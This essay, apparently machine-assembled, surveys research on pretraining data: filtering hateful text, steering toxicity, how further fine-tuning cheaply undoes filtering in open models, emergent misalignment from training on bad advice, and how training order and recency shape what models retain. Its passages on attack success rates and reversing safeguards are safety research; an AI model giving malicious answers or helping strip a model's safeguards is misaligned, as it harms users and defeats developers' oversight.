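Masking and labelling do the least damage to a historian's essay that quotes hateful text, and a developer can combine them. Masking needs a classifier that can find where each quotation starts and ends. If masking also removes the historian's paraphrases, the model loses part of the argument, but that is still better than losing the whole essay.

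If 1,900 of the pamphlet's 2,000 tokens are hateful, masking leaves 100 tokens to learn from and still uses the computation for all 2,000. Dropping the pamphlet is simpler, but a developer may want to keep it so that the model learns to recognise such text. A warning tag suits the pamphlet better than the essay because the warning applies to nearly every sentence in the pamphlet.

It therefore makes sense to have a second-stage judge separate hateful documents from those that only mention hateful language before choosing a treatment. The invented filter's score can't separate them, since the essay and the pamphlet both score above 0.80. Where the judge is unsure, down-weighting the document is a reasonable compromise, because the developer doesn't have to decide which words are hateful or write replacements.

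## What filtering hateful text does to the trained model

Developers remove hateful text because they expect a model trained on less of it to generate less of it. Experiments support this for models tested straight after pretraining. But filtering can also make a model worse at recognising hateful text. Most models get further training before release, and that training can change which pretraining corpus looks better.

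Most of the experiments measure toxicity with Perspective, whose score covers profanity, insults and threats as well as attacks on groups. A lower score may therefore mostly reflect less swearing, and it is weak evidence that the model makes fewer politely worded claims that one group is superior to another.

### Less toxic output and weaker recognition

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. In one series, they took C4 without its usual word-list filter, removed every document whose Perspective score was above a threshold, and trained a model on the rest. They then measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text. To test how well each model recognised toxic text, they first fine-tuned it on labelled examples. The table shows changes relative to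 the model trained on all of C4.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

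The strictest filter halved the model's toxic output and lowered its recognition of toxic text by 5%. Most of that drop came from two test sets of posts meant to fool detectors. On the harder one, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

Longpre and colleagues' lightest filter removed 2.3% of the data and did not change toxic output. It is the closest in size to a hate filter, yet it removed several times the 0.3% of C4 pages that Mendu and colleagues classed as promoting hate or violence. Longpre and colleagues had to discard 14% of the corpus to cut toxic output by 24%, and 39% to halve it. Hardly any of the discarded text can have been hateful by Mendu and colleagues' definition.

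A stricter filter also leaves less text to learn from, and Longpre and colleagues accept that this may explain the losses in question answering. Trhlik and colleagues controlled for this in their small models by deleting the toxic sentences from one copy of their corpus and the same number of harmless sentences from another. Language ability fell equally in both cases, so that loss came from having less text. The preference for stereotypes fell much further when the deleted sentences were toxic, so most of that drop came from removing toxic text in particular. This is the best direct evidence that removing toxic text reduces a model's prejudice, although the corpus was very small.

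Other choices about pretraining data can offset the effect of filtering hateful text. Longpre and colleagues found that removing Wikipedia from the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources, raised toxic output by 4.2%, while removing books lowered it by 6.2%. Filtering C4 for quality made the models' output more toxic. They trained only one model per corpus, so chance could account for the smaller differences.

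They concluded that developers should prioritize recognition during pretraining and use later methods to reduce toxic output. Two years later, another team tested a more extreme version of that advice.

### Adding 4chan text and correcting the model afterwards

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on ordinary text from C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive posts. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points by adding it to a fixed amount of C4, and trained two models on each mixture.

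As expected, models with more 4chan text wrote more toxic text, at least up to a share of 20%. The order reversed when the team corrected the models after pretraining. One correction was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. To find the direction of the shift, the team trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using the output of each attention head (a small unit inside a transformer). It then adjusted the 30 most useful heads at three strengths.

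The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The first is for prompts from ToxiGen, and the second is for Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each correction reduced general ability.

| Correction | C4 only: toxicity | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
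|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 / 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 | 2.71 |
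| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 / 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 | 2.73 |

With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Above 10%, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered C4 model. The two kinds of further training worked best with 10–15% 4chan text.

Strong steering produced the low scores of 2.6 and 7.1, but it also did a lot of damage to the model. With a loss of 3.23 instead of 2.62, the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token drops from about 7.3% to 4.0%. It is fairer to compare corrections that result in similar losses, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the C4 model (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the other test (14.3 against 13.3).

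Training on preferred answers, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses, gives more convincing support. The losses differ by only 0.02, and the 4chan model is less toxic on both tests, by more than half on one.

#### Why more toxic text might help

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal space. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, informal speech, steering away from one also disturbs the other. The team measures the entanglement of concept *i* by its largest overlap with any other concept:

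*E*_i = max |*v*_i · *v*_j|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so *E*_i is 0 when *v*_i is perpendicular to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, where *N* is larger than *M*, the highest entanglement can't be lower than

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*))

The team trained tiny transformers with four dimensions on artificial sequences containing 12 concepts, which makes this limit 0.43. When one group of concepts was rare in the training data, its entanglement was well above the other concepts' level of around 0.8. As the group became more common, the difference disappeared.

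The evidence is less direct for the billion-parameter models, because the team didn't measure how much toxicity's direction overlapped with those of other concepts. The simple classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average when 25% of the training text came from 4chan than when none did, and more of the heads were highly accurate. This suggests that toxicity had become easier to detect inside the model. If the explanation is right, the benefit could shrink in larger models, which have more dimensions available for rare concepts.

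#### What the experiment leaves open

The models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, about a hundredth of what Index-1.9B used, so their training data may have had unusually few examples of every rare concept. The smallest share of 4chan text added was 5%, ten times the share of hateful documents in the invented corpus. The supposedly clean C4 also contains some hateful pages. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding a large amount of forum abuse, but is weak evidence on whether to delete the 0.5% of hateful documents already in a corpus.

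The experiment also had no comparison model trained on an equal amount of harmless forum text, so some of the benefit could have come from informal conversation rather than from toxicity. 4chan posts are blunt, so a model may learn little from them about politely worded claims of superiority.

The team also used 200 automatically optimised attack prompts to try to make the models produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the success rates were 80% and 82%.

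### Large models and unfiltered text

Another argument for keeping bad text is that a large enough model can make use of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tests this for the case where computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. The team applied five standard filters to a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, then trained models of different sizes on each version until more passes over the text stopped helping. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, always did better on filtered text.

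Larger samples needed more training before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens of one Common Crawl collection, the team predicts that training without a filter will work best at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times its estimate for the largest current training runs, so most developers still gain from filtering for quality.

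The study measured only the models' capability, using their loss on three web and educational datasets and their scores on common benchmarks. It didn't measure toxic or hateful output, and the models had no further training after pretraining. Its filters removed foreign-language, repetitive or low-quality pages rather than hateful ones. The strictest discarded 98% of the sample, while the hypothetical hate filter removes 0.7% of its corpus. So a shortage of text is a good reason to reconsider a strict quality filter, but hardly a reason to keep hateful pages.

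The team's account of when bad data does harm is more relevant to hateful text. A large model can learn to treat scrambled pages as a separate kind of text, and in the experiments, adding pages with shuffled words even improved predictions of normal text. But the model has no way to distinguish false statements in normal-looking prose from true ones. The team found few such statements when it searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions. For questions on world religions, an average of 5.9 pages supported the right answer and none contradicted it. But such exams don't include claims about which people deserve to rule, and the team's account predicts that a large model would absorb a scholarly-looking race tract.

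### How long the effect of filtering lasts

Anyone can train a model further once its parameters are public. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether the effects of filtering last through such training, though it filters text about hazardous biology rather than hateful text. The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, leaving out the 8.4% of documents that matched a list of technical terms. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the withheld topics but did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

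The team then trained the filtered models on text about the withheld topics. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas several hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the knowledge. The models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

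Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. Further training on the withheld sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and for the largest model this cost less than $80 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. Each result comes from a single training run.

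The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the further training runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. The effects of filtering last far longer than those of the alternatives, but the computation needed to reverse them is cheap for anyone who has the withheld data. In the biology case, the main obstacle may be assembling specialised text, which the *Deep Ignorance* team thinks could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Protein sequences are mostly public, and so is hateful text, so a person who wants to make a filtered model hateful can download as much as they need. *DETER* (2026) uses filtering as its main baseline and tests whether a developer can do better by using the withheld text to make a model resist learning it later.

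### Why an attitude is harder to remove than a fact

A specific technical fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily infer it. A model doesn't need such information to produce contempt for a group, because it can do so by combining ordinary words. Rathi and Radford also treat filtering that changes a model's character as a separate problem from their own work, which filters tokens to remove medical knowledge.

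*Deep Ignorance* proposes this distinction to explain why its results differ from those on toxic text. In its tests of models released by Maini and colleagues, filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt by further training than unfiltered ones. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody has filtered knowledge and attitudes from the same corpus and compared the results.

An attitude can also return after training on text that isn't hateful. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad advice and found that they began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training had strengthened an internal feature associated with a toxic character. When the researchers activated this feature in the original model, the model became better at predicting all the sets of incorrect advice and worse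 at predicting almost all the correct ones. Training on bad advice therefore tends to strengthen the feature, even if the advice never mentions a group of people. This means that data that passes a screen for hateful text can still make a model misaligned (inclined to act against its developers' intentions). The experiment can't show whether a model pretrained without hateful text would have had such a feature to strengthen.

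### Removing hateful text or correcting the model later

The reason to remove hateful text is that later correction may be missing or may fail. Without correction, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was the more toxic of the two. A company that runs its own model can keep steering switched on, but it can't stop others from switching it off once the parameters are public. The drawbacks of removal are also small. The 42,000 hateful documents that the hypothetical filter catches are 0.4% of the corpus, and Longpre and colleagues' lighter filters lowered recognition of toxic text by under 1%. A developer can partly make up for that loss later with labelled examples, and the 8,000 hateful documents that the hypothetical filter misses remain in the corpus.

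One argument for keeping some hateful text is that developers will correct their models anyway, so only the corrected model matters. After correction, the 4chan models did better under every method that Li and colleagues tried on both corpora. Maini and colleagues' model trained only on the safest text also complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on unfiltered text. Filters make mistakes too. The filter in the invented example removes 28,000 harmless documents, many of which may explain or condemn hatred. If a model can learn contempt from ordinary text, a developer may lose those documents for very little benefit.

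Part of this disagreement comes from treating all flagged text alike. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Li and colleagues separated text that promotes hate from text that reports or rebuts it, and a model may need the reports and rebuttals to recognise hate. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some support from a related problem. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well improved models' behaviour more than removing discussion of AI systems that behave badly. Many of the added documents described a system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, much as a history essay might quote a racist pamphlet and rebut it.

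For a model with public parameters, the evidence favours removing documents that promote hate and keeping those that only mention it. The case for this is weaker when a model stays on its developer's servers, because corrections made after pretraining are harder to undo there. There is no good evidence for adding hateful text to the training data of a large model of either kind.

#### An experiment that would decide

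A developer could settle much of this by pretraining models on six versions of the invented corpus, with labels that people have checked:

| Version of the corpus | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | The starting point for comparison |
| 50,000 hateful documents removed | The effect of removing hate |
| 50,000 random harmless documents removed | The effect of having less text |
| Hateful documents and mentions removed | The value of reports and rebuttals |
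| Hateful text raised to 10% | Whether the 4chan result holds for hate |
| The same amount of harmless forum text added | The effect of informal conversation |

The developer would then give all the models the same training on preferred answers. It would measure hateful output before this training, after it, and at intervals while further training each model on hateful text, to see how quickly the effect wears off. Annotators would apply the decision tree to the output, so that polite claims of superiority count as hateful but quotations don't. To detect a fall in hateful continuations from 1.5% to 1%, the developer would need about 7,700 continuations from each model. A language model could screen most of these, with people checking a sample.

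Keeping the hateful documents would be the better choice if, after correction, the model trained on them wrote no more hate than the model trained without them, recognised hate better, and took as much further training to start writing it again. If it started again much sooner, a developer who publishes its models should remove the documents from the training data. If removing random harmless documents had the same effect as removing hateful ones, the filter would not be useful at this scale.

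At Li and colleagues' model size, one training run takes up to 12 hours on 16 H100 chips. Three runs of each version would take about 3,500 chip-hours, or $14,000 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. A single run at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* takes roughly 190 times as much computation, so a developer would probably repeat only the first two versions at that scale.

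## Why later training data counts for more, and when it does not

If the court report is in the first batch of the invented corpus, 2,499 later updates change the model before training ends, compared with none if it is in the last batch. As this would suggest, the finished model often retains later text more strongly. But most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and text that arrives when the rate is close to zero hardly changes the model.

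### AdamW as a moving average

At step *t*, AdamW updates a parameter θ as follows:

θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) θ_{t−1} − η_t *u*_t

Here η_t is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and *u*_t is the adjustment calculated from the loss. *u*_t equals *m̂*_t / (√*v̂*_t + ε), where *m̂*_t is a running average of recent gradients, *v̂*_t is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

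Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, pointed out that this rule makes each parameter a moving average of past updates. If α_t stands for η_t λ and *x*_t for −*u*_t/λ, the rule becomes

θ_t = (1 − α_t) θ_{t−1} + α_t *x*_t

At each step, AdamW keeps a share 1 − α_t of the old value and adds a share α_t of the new update. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, worked out what this implies when the learning rate changes during training. After two steps, the parameter is

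θ_2 = (1 − α_2)(1 − α_1) θ_0 + (1 − α_2) α_1 *x*_1 + α_2 *x*_2

The update from step 1 has already shrunk by a factor of 1 − α_2, and every later step shrinks it again. At the final step *T*, the update from step *i* has the weight

*c*_i = η_i λ ∏_{j>i} (1 − η_j λ)

where ∏ means multiplying the factors for all the steps after *i*. A step therefore has a high weight if its own learning rate was high and the later steps did little shrinking. The random values that the parameters had before training also keep a share, and all the shares add up to 1.

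AdamW averages over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing this by the length of the run gives the AdamW timescale as a fraction of training:

τ = 1/(ηλ*T*)

If the learning rate changes during the run, η in this formula is its peak.

### A worked example

For example, a run might have 100,000 steps, a peak learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and no warm-up. The product ηλ is then 0.00003, so AdamW averages over about 33,000 steps and τ is 1/3.

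At a constant learning rate, the last tenth of the steps carries 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^10,000 of the weight, or about 26%. The first tenth carries about 2%, because at least 90,000 later steps have shrunk its updates.

The result is very different if the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero. If *s* is the fraction of training still to come, a step's weight is now proportional to

*s* · e^(−*s*²/2τ)

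A step's weight is highest when *s* is √τ, or 0.58, which is about 42% of the way through training. The last tenth of the steps gets only about 1.5% of the total weight. The table adds two other schedules that developers use.

| Learning rate | Share left to initial values | First tenth of steps | Last tenth of steps | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 2% | 26% | At the last step |
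| Falls steadily to a tenth of its peak | 19% | 6% | 4% | 50% of the way through |
| Falls steadily to zero | 22% | 7% | 1.5% | 42% of the way through |
| Drops to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps | 12% | 4% | 0.3% | Just before the drop |

The timescale matters as much as the schedule. When the learning rate falls steadily to zero, the peak comes 1 − √τ of the way through training, as long as τ is below 1. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues found in *Power Lines* (2025) that the best τ falls from about 1.0 for models trained on one token per parameter to about 0.01 for those trained on 1,000. Those values would put the peak at the very start of training and 90% of the way through, respectively. Wang and Aitchison had found that the best timescale hardly changes with dataset size, but they mostly trained image models that made many passes through the same data.

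If τ is much larger than 1, later steps shrink earlier updates very little, so each update's weight depends mainly on the learning rate at that step. One pass through the invented corpus takes only 2,500 steps, so τ would be about 13 with the same settings. At a constant learning rate, the first step would have 93% of the weight of the last.

The moving average is a simplification because it treats the updates as a fixed list, although each update depends on the parameters that earlier steps produced. An early step can therefore have a tiny weight in the final average and still influence every later update.

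### The training re-evaluation curve

The weights measure how much of an update is still present in the finished model, but not whether it still helps. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured retention directly. They ran each finished model on its own training batches, in the original order, and recorded the loss on each one:

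*L*_re(*t*) = *L*(*B*_t; θ_T)

The training re-evaluation curve plots the loss of the final model, with parameters θ_T, on each batch *B*_t from training step *t*. All the batches came from the same shuffled mixture, so they were equally hard on average, and equal retention would produce a flat line. Instead, the curve had a valley. The loss on early batches was about the same as on unseen text. It was lower for batches from later in training, and with some schedules it rose again before the end.

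The weights alone don't predict this shape. When the learning rate rose and fell several times, the weights had several peaks, but the early peaks barely lowered the curve. Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to what they call minimiser drift. An update moves the parameters towards values that suit its batch, given the state of the rest of the model. As the rest of the model changes, different values suit that batch, so the old update becomes less useful and can even raise the loss on the text it came from.

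Their prediction formula therefore discounts early steps:

predicted curve = 1 − *c*(*t̂*)^*p* · *t̂*^*m*

Here *t̂* is the fraction of training completed and *c*(*t̂*) is the rescaled weight at that point. A value of 1 means the model does no better on the batch than on unseen text. The exponent *p* makes little difference, so it is fixed at 0.5. The exponent *m* sets the size of the discount, which is larger when τ is short or the model trains on more tokens per parameter. In the worked example with a steady fall to zero, an *m* of 2 would move the best-retained point from 42% to 82% of the way through training, and an *m* of 5 to 91%.

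The team fitted a rule for *m* on models with 111 million parameters. Curves predicted from this rule had a correlation of about 0.98 with the measured ones for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. The predictions cover the shape of the curve but not its depth.

Another test compared two training runs of a 3.9-billion-parameter model. Both used the same data, learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and so weighted the data identically. One run started from random parameters, while the other continued from a model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. The continued run began about 98% of the way through its total training, so the discount hardly affected it. The two measured curves differed as the formula predicted.

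### Placing good data at different points

A developer with a small amount of especially useful text would want to place it at the point in training where the model retains it best. To test whether the curve identifies that point, Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mixture rich in code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, placing the code mixture in a different tenth of training each time. They measured how well each model predicted code-rich text it had not seen.

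Under all three schedules, the best model was the one that trained on the code where the re-evaluation curve was lowest:

- When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, the best place was before the drop. The ordinary training loss falls quickly just after the drop, which might tempt a developer to put the code there. But with the settings of the worked example, all the steps after the drop together carry under 1% of the weight.
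- When the learning rate fell steadily to a tenth of its peak, the low point again predicted the best place.
- When it fell steadily to zero, the last tenth was best. The curve turned upwards in the final steps but was still lowest on average in that tenth. A smaller amount of code might therefore do better slightly before the end.

All 30 models predicted code better than a model trained only on general text. But mixing the code evenly through the run was better than every placement except the best one. The models' losses on general text support the same account, because they were highest when code replaced general text at the low point.

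#### The 3.9-billion-parameter run

The team next tested data placement on the 3.9-billion-parameter model. After its learning rate had fallen to zero, they raised the rate again and trained the model on another 18 billion tokens, 1.3 billion of which came from a mixture with much more mathematics. They placed this mixture either just after the middle of the extra training, where the curve was low, or at the end.

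The earlier position gave better predictions of unseen mathematical text at all three learning rates tested. The differences were small, which is unsurprising given that the mathematics mixture makes up only 0.14% of all training. At the highest learning rate, even the earlier position left the model worse at mathematics than it was before the extra training.

#### Llama 3 405B

The curve may also explain a result at Meta. According to Bergsma and colleagues, Meta ended the training of its Llama 3 models on practice problems from two mathematics tests. This greatly improved the model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion.

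For the larger model, the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens, or about three steps with batches of 16 million tokens. If the weight decay was 0.1, those steps would account for less than 0.00003% of the weight in the final parameters, so the model could have learned almost nothing from the problems.

The explanation is plausible, but the team did not retrain the model to check it. A model of that size may also have had less to gain from school mathematics. Feng and colleagues provide better evidence because they trained models that began using the best data at different points. They got the best results when it filled the final 40% of training, which matches the valley that Bergsma and colleagues later predicted for that run.

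### Traces of training order in published models

If models retain late text better, we should be able to detect the order of their training data from their outputs. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this idea to test whether one model derives from another. They took passages from the training data of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is public, and measured the correlation between a passage's position in training and the probability a model assigns to it.

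Some passages are easier to predict than others, regardless of their position in the training order. To correct for this, the team divided each passage's probability by the probability an unrelated reference model gave it. The passages had been shuffled before training, so a model that never trained on them in that order should show no correlation between position and probability. A Pythia model trained on similar data in a different order showed almost none.

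The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The models tended to assign higher probabilities to passages that appeared later in training. In all but six cases, the chance of getting such a strong correlation by luck was at most one in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged.

The effect is clear but very small. When the team tested models on their own training data, the correlations between training order and passage probability were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, training order explains only about 1% of the variation between passages, which is too little to tell from the probability of a single court report whether a model trained on it early or late.

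The traces also last a long time, since new training weakens the effects of old text without removing them completely. One OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data. The team could still detect the order of that first pass, though they needed 64 million tokens of test passages.

### Order encoded in a model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, can also contain information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. The questions were about famous people, but the researchers replaced their names with random strings so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about them.

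They then asked the finished model new questions about these people and averaged its activations for each set. The six averages lay almost on a straight line in the model's internal space, in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it had not been trained on. After some extra training on two sets, the model itself could identify which of the two a name came from with about 80% accuracy.

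When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, that set moved to the most recent end of the line. This suggests that the direction reflects when the model last saw a set rather than when it first saw it. Tripling the number of passes through one set also pushed it further along the line, so the amount of training matters too. Recency isn't the whole explanation. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the model had seen every set equally recently, but the classifier could still separate the first from the last with 63% accuracy (guessing would give 50%).

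#### Simpler explanations

The classifier might only have been detecting larger activations or greater confidence for recent names. The researchers checked this by selecting names from two training stages so that six measures of the activations, including their overall size, had the same distribution in both groups. They did the same with seven measures of the model's output that might reflect confidence. If these measures explained the result, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the balanced data should have dropped to 50%.

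At eight of the ten word positions tested, balancing lowered accuracy no more than randomly discarding the same amount of data. Balancing the confidence of longer sampled answers lowered accuracy by several percentage points, so confidence may be a small part of the explanation. The effect also appeared when the model saw each training example only once, but disappeared when the sets were mixed from the start.

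The researchers used the Adafactor optimiser with no weight decay and a constant learning rate, so AdamW's shrinking of old updates can't have produced the ordering. They fine-tuned on narrow, artificial data, and they don't know whether the same ordering forms when a model trains from scratch on a shuffled web corpus.

### When early data has a strong influence

In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) asked how the finished model's loss on other text would change if one document were left out of the training step that used it. Measuring this exactly would require a new training run for every document, so they estimated it from gradients saved during a single run.

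In their estimate, each later step *k* multiplies the document's effect by **I** − η_k **H**_k, where **I** is the identity matrix and **H**_k describes how sharply the loss curves for that step's batch. This factor plays a similar role to 1 − η_j λ in the AdamW weights, but it depends on what the later batches contain. An early document's effect fades faster when the model can learn the same thing from many later documents. In the invented corpus, where every batch has about 20 hateful documents, a common insult in the first batch would soon lose its separate influence, while the only essay on an obscure racist doctrine might keep more of its influence.

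For a model with 410 million parameters, the team found that training data had high influence for a very short period at the start, low influence for a long stretch after that, and gradually rising influence later in training. A practical test supported the finding about the start. Choosing training batches carefully instead of at random improved a model, and doing so only in the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of doing so throughout.

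Bergsma and colleagues dispute this, because both the AdamW weights and their re-evaluation curves suggest that early batches have very little influence on the final parameters. The two findings may be compatible, because they measure different things. The re-evaluation curve shows whether a model still does better on a batch than on new text, while Wang, Song and colleagues estimated how a batch affects predictions of other text. An early batch could improve what the model learns later even if the model retains none of the batch's wording.

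#### Primacy bias and model size

Early data can also make later learning harder. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias. They compare a model that starts on the target data with one that starts on something else, then give both the same later training. If *ℓ* is the loss on the target data, primacy bias is the gap that remains after very long training:

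Δ = *ℓ*(other data first) − *ℓ*(target data first)

Among small image-recognition networks, narrow ones that first trained on pictures with random labels did permanently worse, even after four times as much later training. The gap nearly vanished in wide networks. Narrow networks also tended to reuse more of the units that had been most active on the random labels, which suggests that they had less spare capacity for the new task.

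The authors then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of the run, some models trained on English and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all trained mostly on English. At every size, the models that started on other data had a higher final loss on English.

This is weak evidence that order caused the gap. A quarter of the second half of training was not English, so the models that started on English spent 87.5% of their steps on English, while the others spent only 37.5%. Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for the models to converge, but the largest model saw only about 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, or 1.4 bytes per parameter, so it could easily have kept learning from more English.

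Their remedy has the same problem, because it changes the amount of English in training as well as its timing. It replaces 30% of all updates with updates on English text from the start of the run, which raises the share of steps spent on English from 37.5% to about 56%. This lowered the loss on English and, more encouragingly, the average loss on English and the other data together. A fairer test would give every model the same total amount of each kind of text and change only the order.

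The training settings also limit what the experiment shows about most large models. Harwani and Zheng used Adam without weight decay and kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Under the moving-average account, these settings give every step after the warm-up the same weight. Weight decay steadily shrinks earlier updates, so early data may be easier to displace in runs that use it.

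### Remembering a text and learning from it

A model can predict a training document well either because it has memorised the wording or because it has learned something that applies to similar documents. Training order seems to affect memorisation more consistently than general ability.

The re-evaluation curve mostly measures the first of these. A model with about the same loss on its early batches as on new text has kept little that is specific to those batches, but it may still have learned much of its grammar and general knowledge from them. The valley also becomes shallower with longer training, as Bergsma and colleagues saw when they increased the training data for 111-million-parameter models from 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. Index-1.9B was trained on nearly 1,500 tokens per parameter, so the order of its data may have made less difference to what it memorised.

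Better retention doesn't always mean a better model. In the extra training of the 3.9-billion-parameter model, the highest learning rate produced the deepest valley in the re-evaluation loss curve but the worst predictions of unseen mathematics. Re-evaluation loss was also unreliable for comparing schedules. In the code experiment, some models had a higher loss where the code was placed but still predicted new code better than models trained with a different schedule. The curve can help a developer choose where to place data within one schedule, but it can't identify the best schedule.

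As Bergsma and colleagues note, Biderman and colleagues found in 2023 that the passages Pythia models could recite exactly were scattered across training, with little relation to order. Kuditipudi and colleagues, who used probabilities instead of recitation, did find an effect of order in the same family of models. The results are compatible because recitation picks out only the passages a model has memorised most strongly, while averaging probabilities over many passages reveals tiny differences.

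Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a model in two stages that covered the same people but used different questions about them. A classifier could identify which stage had contained a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and it lost even that ability after mixed training. The activations are therefore a much more reliable guide to when the model learned about a person than to when it saw a particular sentence.

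Bergsma and colleagues suggest studying whether placing biased or other undesirable text away from the low point of the curve would reduce how much of it a model retains. A developer who decides to keep a flagged text, such as a racist pamphlet, could put it early in training, where the model would probably forget its wording. But the pamphlet might still affect how the model interprets later text about the group it attacks. None of these experiments compared the prejudice of models trained on hateful text early with that of models trained on it late.

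## Dating documents and keeping a model's knowledge current

"Recent" can describe how up to date a text is, as well as how late it appears in training. Someone who asks a model who coaches a football club wants the current coach, but a model trained on text collected up to 2024 can still give its most accurate answers about 2020, partly because web snapshots accumulate old pages.

### Why knowledge lags behind the last snapshot

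Suppose that 100 new web pages a year name the current coach of a club, and that 80% of the pages online in one year are still online the next. A developer combines one snapshot per year from 2020 to 2024 without removing duplicates. The number of copies of pages written in year *w* is

*N*(*w*) = 100 Σ_s 0.8^(*s* − *w*)

where the sum runs over the snapshots *s* from 2020 or from year *w*, whichever is later.

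| Year of writing | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in the corpus | 110 | 215 | 336 | 295 | 244 | 180 | 100 |

The 2020 coach appears in over three times as many page copies as the 2024 coach, even though the newest pages are the most numerous in every snapshot. Deduplication would even out the counts if the copies were identical, but pages often change slightly between crawls. People also keep writing about old facts, so a 2024 article may recount the 2020 season, but nobody has yet had time to look back on 2024.

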